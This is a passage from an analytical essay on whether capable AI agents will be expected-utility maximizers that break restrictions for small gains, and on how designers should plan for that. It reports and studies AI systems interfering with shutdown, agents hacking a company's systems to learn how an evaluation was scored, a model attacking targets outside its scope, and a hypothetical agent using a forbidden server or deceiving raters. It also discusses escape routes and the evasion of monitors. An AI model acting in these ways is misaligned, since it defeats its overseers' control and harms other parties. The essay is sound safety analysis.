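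Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent will not accept any risk of C, however small. It will pay a penny to remove a chance of C, whether that chance is 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The agent does not suffer a sure loss, because it gets a reduction in risk that it wants, though this may be a poor use of a penny.

Barrington's agents with absolute constraints violate continuity in this way. The coherence argument therefore gives no reason to think a capable agent would abandon such constraints, even though an agent with them is not an expected-utility maximizer.

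Thornley makes a broader objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none stating that an agent that doesn't look like an expected-utility maximizer risks choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

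Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If it doesn't, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the owner of the egg and a dollar the album in exchange for both, and then offering the egg alone in exchange for the album. An owner who accepts both swaps loses a dollar, but nothing in the owner's preferences requires accepting both. Thornley proposes a simple policy that prevents the loss, which is never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Someone who has given up the egg and the dollar would then refuse the egg alone. He argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as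 long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead.

A preferential gap would also change how an agent responds to small gains. Suppose the migration agent has no preference between complying with a 0.990 chance of success and using the reserved server with a 0.991 chance, and would still have none if the server gave it a 0.992 chance. A gain of 0.001 then does not decide its choice. Like the epsilon-optimal agent, it might still use the server, because its preferences do not favour compliance either.

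Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He proved a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other. If nobody can lead the agent through a cycle of moves at a loss, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley replied that this rules out circular preferences but does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah agreed that there were no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he thought the definition odd and said that critics had already made the point about completeness in other words.

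Bales, who is interested only in predicting behaviour, suspects that the money pump for completeness works. If he is right, Thornley's way of avoiding the conclusion fails, but Barrington's is still available.

### How hard would a capable agent try to avoid losses?

The argument also assumes that developers, competition and AI systems' own work on their successors will remove any weakness that a money pump could exploit. Bales doubts that they will remove every such weakness. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies presumably keep majority voting because nobody exploits these circular preferences often enough to matter, or because voting has other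 advantages.

An AI system might tolerate the same weakness. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. Meeting all four conditions would not protect the agent from fraud, threats or a trader who understands the market better. So its developers might protect it better by improving its knowledge of finance. Exact maximization also takes an impractical amount of computation when an agent's model of the world is detailed.

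Bales thinks a weaker conclusion still holds, which is that pressure to avoid losses may push AI systems towards maximizing, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that coherence arguments can count against behaviour that they do not rule out.

This weaker conclusion matters when gains are small. A habit of passing up 0.001 on each migration is not a money pump, and it might persist under considerable pressure. The same pressure would act much more strongly on an agent that passed up 0.5.

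### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Shah raised a different problem in 2018. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. An agent can therefore maximize a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent's utility function could simply rate whatever the agent did above every alternative.

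Even the agent in the money pump fits this description. Bales imagines that it prefers a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. In that case, it gets what it wants each time and merely pays for variety.

If the migration agent always obeys the operators, its behaviour fits a utility function that gives 1 for obeying and 0 for anything else. If it always uses the reserved server, its behaviour fits a utility function that counts only finished migrations. Both agents are maximizers, so the argument's first premise is true of both, but g is negative for the first and positive for the second. A proof that all advanced AI systems maximize expected utility would therefore not establish which kind people will build.

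To predict anything about an agent's behavior, a theorist has to limit the utility functions it might have. Bales suggests studying how current training methods shape goals, or arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple ones. Some simple goals would be worrying. For example, an agent that values every chess game it wins, at any time and in any place, could always use more resources and would have a reason to survive. But this prediction depends mostly on the assumption about goals, and Bales wonders whether that assumption would be more informative than the mathematics of expected utility.

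In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo judged Shah broadly right but considered the issue more complex than Shah had made it. Ngo later lost confidence in two of his own definitions. The *Comment* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah himself thinks there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will have goals, but that these arguments do not come from coherence theorems.

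### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky has replied that the critics pay too much attention to individual theorems. In remarks that Thornley collects in the appendix to *There are no coherence theorems*, he compares many results, with different assumptions, to spotlights pointing at the same structure. He says their common lesson is that "a plan lacking in clumsiness, is possessing of coherence". He also thinks no rival to expected utility has comparable support.

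He also objects to people who hope to build an agent that is good at optimizing without expected utilities. He says they treat the utilities as a removable part, when that structure is what makes an agent good at anything. This is close to the claim on MIRI's 2025 web pages that solving hard problems involves getting around obstacles.

A further reply is Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital that sufficiently optimized agents will *appear* coherent to people. A superintelligence might still have inconsistent preferences, but if a person could spot an inconsistency and profit from it, the agent or its developers would probably have found and removed it already. This argument extends his idea of efficiency from single choices to whole patterns of choice and avoids the objection that exact maximization takes too much computation.

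These replies give some reason to expect a capable agent to use time, money and computing power consistently, since an agent that regularly wasted all three would not be very capable. But they do not explain why its goals would give no weight to obeying people. An agent that values obedience could waste no computing time and still give up a gain of 0.001 to follow an instruction. MIRI's researchers expect that kind of obedience to be hard to instil, but their reasons concern training and the off-switch, not money pumps.

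### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to work out where they disagreed in the comments under Arbital's page on the nearest unblocked strategy. Christiano said that he tends to treat such problems as reasons to reject a whole approach, such as giving an AI an explicit goal. When he says he does not expect a problem, he means that reasonable people will not pursue designs that have it. He suspected that other AI researchers often mean the same when they dismiss Yudkowsky's warnings, because they do not believe that sophisticated AI systems will be agents with explicitly represented goals.

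Yudkowsky proposed the question mentioned earlier, whether advanced agents will choose by consequences or take a maximum over a rich space of options. He would answer yes. He expected Christiano to answer no and cite "approval agents", which choose actions according to how highly an overseer would rate them. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would also take a maximum once somebody specified their design in more detail. He asked whether this was a fair account, and the thread contains no answer from Christiano.

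Yudkowsky's bet looks reasonable for the simplest design, an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This agent applies arg-max to ratings, so replacing the goal changes which gains it acts on, but it still acts on any gain, however small. Suppose the migration agent worked this way. If the operators would mark it down for using the reserved server, g would be negative and the agent would comply. But if using the server and describing the plan confusingly would earn a rating 0.001 higher than honest compliance, the agent would do that instead.

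Christiano's position is stronger for systems that do not search over all possible actions, or that learn to imitate an overseer's choices instead of looking for the highest-rated action. Current language models are partly like this, and researchers have begun to test how closely their choices resemble a maximizer's.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They used a set of 500 outcomes and repeated each question with the options in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a language model prefers x to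 y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose by tossing a coin. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of their prizes, as expected-utility theory requires.

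Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings, but a perfect maximizer would do it every time. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the estimated utilities.

The fitted formula describes probabilistic choice rather than arg-max. Suppose two options differ in mean utility by 0.001 and each has a standard deviation of 0.05. The formula then gives the better option a 50.6 per cent chance of being chosen, whereas a maximizer would choose it every time. If the difference is 0.5, the better option is almost certain to be chosen. A language model can therefore have very consistent preferences when differences in utility are large and still be almost indifferent when they are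 small. The variation may shrink as models improve, since Mazeika and colleagues found larger models more decisive.

Their way of combining answers can also hide some inconsistency. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, its choice reverses when the order changes, but the combined result is an even split that looks like indifference.

In a result that bears directly on restrictions, Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences, especially their strongest ones, had changed. They call this a decline in corrigibility but stress that it does not show that current models resist being changed, since the models only stated which futures they preferred.

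A model may also fail to act on a preference that it states consistently. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the preference tests with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, so the stated preferences were largely consistent. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund either something the model had ranked highly or something it had ranked low.

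| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward or low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" or told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful reward or no reward | 40.5% |

The judges were other language models, which did not see the promised rewards. Offering the preferred reward made no reliable difference for any combination of model and task, whereas an appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of 28. So the models could have done better work to get what they had said they preferred, but they did not.

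One possible explanation is that the models did not believe the sponsor existed. They did worse work when success would fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a model may have learned to hold back from anything that looks harmful, whether or not it believes the story. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices in a questionnaire are not evidence of what will motivate a model elsewhere. If they are right, a positive g calculated from stated preferences would not predict that a model will break a rule.

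There is also evidence that models are inconsistent when they judge on someone else's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies models that read a person's description of their preferences and then assess offers of items at given prices. The inconsistency is a warning for anyone who uses a model to estimate people's utilities, but the study does not test the model's own preferences.

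### Tests of shutdown

Behaviour in realistic tasks is more relevant than answers to a questionnaire. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI systems, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a set of maths problems. Palisade presented this as early evidence for the self-preservation drive that Omohundro predicted in 2008.

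Neel Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind read the models' reasoning and suspected instead that the models were confused. Some models reasoned that they had been told to finish the problems and so ought to prevent the shutdown, or that the shutdown was a puzzle they were meant to solve. The interference stopped when the researchers told the models that allowing shutdown was more important than finishing, and also when they said that another model would complete the work.

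Palisade's researchers replied that this explanation was incomplete. In their own tests, some models still interfered after explicit instructions about priority, and harder maths problems made almost no difference.

The two changes to the instructions test different things. Telling a model that another will finish the job removes the gain from resisting shutdown if its only goal is a finished job, so even a pure maximizer of finished jobs would stop resisting. Telling it that shutdown matters more leaves that gain in place, so the same maximizer would keep interfering. The models in Nanda's test did not, so they either gave some weight to instructions or treated them as evidence of what their task was.

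### What a rate of rule-breaking can show

Reports from 2026 describe more serious conduct by more capable agents. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

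METR's conclusion fits agents that pursue reward on their current task, because agents that want a high score have a reason to study the scorer. But about 500 agents did not join. Identical maximizers with the same information and options would all have made the same choice, unless two options tied for best. The agents may have differed in what they knew and what they were doing at the time, so their different choices do not rule out maximizing.

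The UK AI Security Institute reported similar conduct in simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were off for the Astra tests.

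The institute found that the odds of a completed attack were about six times as high for Astra, but this does not show that Astra is six times as willing to break rules. A less capable model might have tried as often and failed more, or never have noticed the opportunity. The difference might therefore reflect the original argument's third premise, about finding a way around the restriction, rather than its first.

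Suppose three versions of the migration agent each use the reserved server on 29 per cent of nights, for different reasons.

| How the agent behaves | One night replayed 100 times | All gains made larger |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes, and g is positive on 29 per cent of nights | 0 or 100 uses | More nights with a breach |
| Breaks the rule at random, whatever the gain | About 29 uses | No change |
| Always tries to use the server but often fails | 100 attempts, about 29 uses | No change |

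Testers cannot tell these agents apart from an overall rate, but they might be able to by replaying the same night. They would have to restore everything the agent knew and had done so far, because an early difference can change which options it has later.

Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so a model could give mixed results from the same starting point even if its reasoning tended to favour the best plan. Testers can remove much of this randomness by making the model pick the most probable token every time, but that token need not belong to the plan with the highest expected utility.

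A better test would change the gain, g, in small steps while holding everything else fixed. A maximizer that gives the rule no weight should switch from never breaking it to always breaking it as g passes zero. One that gives the rule a fixed weight should switch at a higher gain. A softmax policy should break the rule gradually more often as g rises, and an agent that breaks rules out of habit should change little. Testers would need very many runs to detect a response to a gain of 0.001, for the same reason that training has trouble learning from a gain that small.

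## Should designers assume a maximizer even if they do not expect one?

Designers have to choose a design long before anyone can run such fine-grained tests, so some researchers use the argument as a design standard. They ask whether the system would still be safe if it acted on every positive gain, and they reject the design if it would not, even when they doubt that they are building a maximizer.

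### No search for a way out

MIRI's version of this standard is the non-adversarial principle, under which no part of an AI should search for ways to defeat its designers. Arbital's justification is that people are responsible for what happens inside the computer, because all of it follows from code they chose to run, and so does any code the AI writes later. A search for an escape route at best wastes computing power.

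Soares and colleagues compare restricting an agent that would still gain from defeating the restriction to fixing a toaster the wrong way. An engineer who realizes that a toaster will burn the bread should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Designers make the same mistake if they withhold the reserved server's password from the migration agent but still let the agent gain from using the server.

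Designers can hardly be sure that an AI's search for a way around a restriction will fail, because they can check only the escape routes they think of. Arbital mentions an AI that sends mobile-phone signals by varying how it uses its memory, and one that persuades its operators to release it. People have already thought of both, so the real danger is a route no one has thought of.

Nobody yet knows how to follow the principle. MIRI's attempts to make an agent accept an off-switch left the agent with other reasons to interfere with it, and according to Arbital, simple fixes in general can be expected to do the same. For example, an AI that wants its off-switch pressed whenever people want it pressed has a reason to influence what people want. An AI that never thought about the switch would avoid these problems, but any good model of its surroundings would probably include the switch.

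An AI might also value a safety measure too much. Yudkowsky imagines one that wants so much to stay in its box that it builds a superintelligence outside to keep it inside. He suggests aiming first for an AI that leaves safety measures alone. But if the AI rewrites its own code, being indifferent to a safety routine gives it no reason to copy that routine into the new version.

### The omnipotence test

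Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* turns the principle into a thought experiment in which designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be a disaster, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such power. Similarly, if NASA found that an alignment of four planets would make its software blow up a rocket's engines, its engineers would fix the software even if no such alignment was due for a century.

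With unlimited power, the migration agent could finish the job for certain on its own machine, so it would gain nothing by breaking the rule against using the reserved server. It still fails this test, because every outcome with a finished migration would have a utility of 1, including those in which the other teams lose all their data, and the agent might pick any of them. The test can therefore reveal omissions in the utility function even when the agent has nothing to gain from breaking the rule.

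Arbital's omnipotence test asks whether an AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly gained unlimited power. An AI can pass without knowing how to use that power well. For example, it could pause when it notices that it has gained an ability nobody has reviewed, and resume only after a programmer approves the ability. Arbital recommends this over having programmers watch for sudden gains and press a pause button, because a button works only if the programmers can react in time.

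Paul Christiano objected in a comment that the test was "pretty ambitious" for an AI with many subsystems, if it required safety even when only one subsystem became omniscient. He did not expect differences that large to go unnoticed, and thought designers could say fairly precisely how large a difference was safe. The reply was that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or suspend itself. Christiano was willing to rely on an estimate of how powerful each part would become, which designers following the test are supposed to avoid.

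### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to prevent harm. A directed AI wants to do the right thing in a given domain. A limited AI does not think or act in domains where its designers have not finished aligning it. Opposing an AI means trying to stop it from doing harm it would do if it could.

| Approach | What designers do about the reserved server | If the agent gets the password anyway |
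|---|---|---|
| Directing | Give other teams' work its proper weight in the agent's goal | It uses the server only if that is better for everyone overall |
| Limiting | Let the agent plan only with approved machines | It ignores the server |
| Opposing | Withhold the password | It uses the server for a gain of 0.001 |

Arbital recommends directing or limiting the AI rather than opposing it, because opposition works only while the designers' defences are better than the AI's search. It still recommends opposition as a fallback, in case the designers made a mistake in directing or limiting the AI. If the AI ever tries to escape, the designers should be astonished and find out which assumption was wrong, even if the containment held.

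### What security engineers gain by assuming the worst

This way of thinking comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Bruce Schneier recalls a company that sold ant farms without ants and mailed the ants later. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer gave.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, explains why rare failures matter. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might construct one. A maximizer's search poses a similar problem, because the highest-scoring action may be extremely rare among all possible actions.

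The dialogue's main example is a file of passwords. A programmer might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the computer, but an attacker who can read the file can probably find the key too, and hiding seven keys would not help much more. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, which is a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but cannot unscramble. The system is safe even if somebody reads the file. Engineers still protect the file in case the hash has a flaw, and AI designers might similarly keep a containment system in case their design has one.

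Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) uses the inventors of public-key encryption as an example. They assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message, although they knew this was usually false. A method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. If no such method had existed, they would have learned that messages needed some other kind of protection. A commenter on the post adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one.

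The main benefit of assuming a maximizer is that designers do not have to predict how ingenious the system will be. An agent that gains nothing by using unapproved machines will leave them alone, however many ways it can think of to reach them.

### Christiano's worst case

Researchers outside MIRI also reason from the worst case, including some who doubt that advanced AI systems will be maximizers. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) looks for a training method for which he cannot think of a plausible story where the AI ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He proposes a method, looks for a story in which it fails, and then tries to improve the method.

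In one scenario, an AI predicts what cameras would record after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, the winning plan might be to tamper with the cameras so that they show convincing fake footage. Christiano thinks this is fairly likely to happen eventually, but he would reject the method even if such tampering were only plausible.

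His standard is less demanding than the omnipotence test because the stories have to fit what people know about the world. He found that one of his own stories, about an AI that simulates the world in complete physical detail, was impossible in its original version because the computer would have to simulate itself, but a revised version remained plausible. He estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method that passes, and he expected even a successful method to need a great deal of practical testing.

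Yudkowsky objected to Christiano calling this kind of misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure, because he regards it as the default result of optimizing for almost anything. Christiano compared the failure to a malicious zip file that makes a computer record everything its owner types. That can easily happen if programmers take no precautions, but he thinks well-written code should be able to rule it out. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all finished bridges stand, even though most possible bridges would fall down. The reply was that finished bridges stand because somebody knows how to design them, and nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

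Shlegeris distinguishes a misaligned AI from the training algorithm that might produce it, which limits how far designers should take the worst case. A misaligned AI may look for every gap in its safeguards, so closing half of them achieves little. But the training algorithm has no goal of producing a misaligned AI. If half the policies it might find are safe, designers have an even chance of getting a safe one. They can therefore assign a probability to getting a maximizer from training, while assuming that any maximizer they do get will use any loophole it can find.

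### When is the precaution worth it?

Suppose a precaution against maximizing lowers the migration agent's chance of success each night by 0.002, an expected loss of 20 migrations over 10,000 nights. Without the precaution, a maximizer would do damage equal to the value of 5,000 migrations. If the precaution always works, it is worth taking when the probability that the agent is a maximizer exceeds 20/5,000, or 0.4 per cent. If it works half the time, the threshold is 0.8 per cent. Designers can therefore have good reason to plan for a maximizer even when they are almost certain they are not building one.

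Elaborate precautions are harder to justify if the possible damage is small. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a consulting company, suggested that large firms decline the elaborate precautions their security experts want because fraud costs them only a tiny fraction of what they spend each year. That is sensible for losses a firm can survive, but not for an AI that nobody can correct. Precautions can also be expensive. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security standards caused OpenAI significant costs and delays.

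Designers who assume a maximizer might also spend their effort on the wrong threat. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the migration agent is a maximizer, and a 5 per cent chance that it will do the same damage by misreading a server's label, they should fix the labels first. Some of the models that interfered with shutdown in 2025 may have been confused about their instructions. Removing an agent's incentive to break a rule does not stop it from breaking the rule by mistake or by copying someone who broke it. Withholding the password helps in all these cases, which is another reason to keep containment as a fallback.

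Shlegeris describes a way to decide where effort is most useful. If the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped logistic curve, a little extra progress raises that chance about 25 times as much when it is 50 per cent as when it is 1 or 99 per cent. Someone who is fairly optimistic should therefore prepare for situations worse than they expect, while a pessimist should prepare for better ones.

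### Can a standard that nothing passes be useful?

MIRI's 2015 paper ended without a design that met all its criteria. If every design fails a test, the test does not tell a company which one to build. A graded standard would be more useful, and a commenter on Christiano's post suggested five levels:

1. Designers can explain how the method is supposed to work.
2. They have looked hard for failures, and none seems the likeliest outcome.
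3. They cannot think of a plausible failure.
4. They cannot think of a physically possible failure.
5. They can also argue for the method's safety from concrete premises, each very likely to be true.

Christiano thought the third and fourth differed only in degree. A safety case is another way to compare designs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A design can meet that standard without being safe at unlimited power.

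Soares and colleagues answer part of this objection. They use the shutdown button as a small formal model for studying correction in general, and do not expect to attach literal buttons to real agents with the techniques in their paper. A design that fails in the model shows which kind of reasoning to distrust. Christiano similarly doubts that a method which fails for simple kinds of thinking will work for complicated ones, and he has seen no proposal whose safety depends on complexity. These are good replies to someone who adds a penalty to a maximizer and hopes it will work in a real system even though it fails in the model. They are weaker against a design in which the agent does not compare its options on a single scale, because the model assumes that it does.

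Treating a model as an adversary might also make it behave like one, though only if the resulting safeguards become part of its training. If graders penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, it might learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 advise developers to hide the reasoning from automated graders so that models do not learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. MIRI's principle covers this concern because it applies to safety measures too.

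### What developers assumed in 2026

OpenAI's published plans combine both approaches. The September guidelines call alignment training the first line of defence, as MIRI would, and describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that the company cannot yet make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on containment and monitoring during training. It assumes that any single safeguard may fail, and since the Hugging Face attack it no longer trusts containment alone. Containment still has a much larger role in this plan than as the fallback Arbital describes. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses, which a strict reading of the non-adversarial principle would forbid. InfoCom's *Η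 OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. Under the omnipotence test, designers would seek safety without relying on any such limit.

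Critics doubt that developers can rely this heavily on monitoring for long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures in a long-running internal model that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and concluded that the experience supported releasing systems gradually and learning from their use. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause and accepted monitoring as an additional defence, but rejected it as a medium- or long-term solution for models that get around their restrictions to finish a task. He thought gradual release could work if developers used each failure to find the underlying problem, but would be a "time bomb" if they only patched each one.
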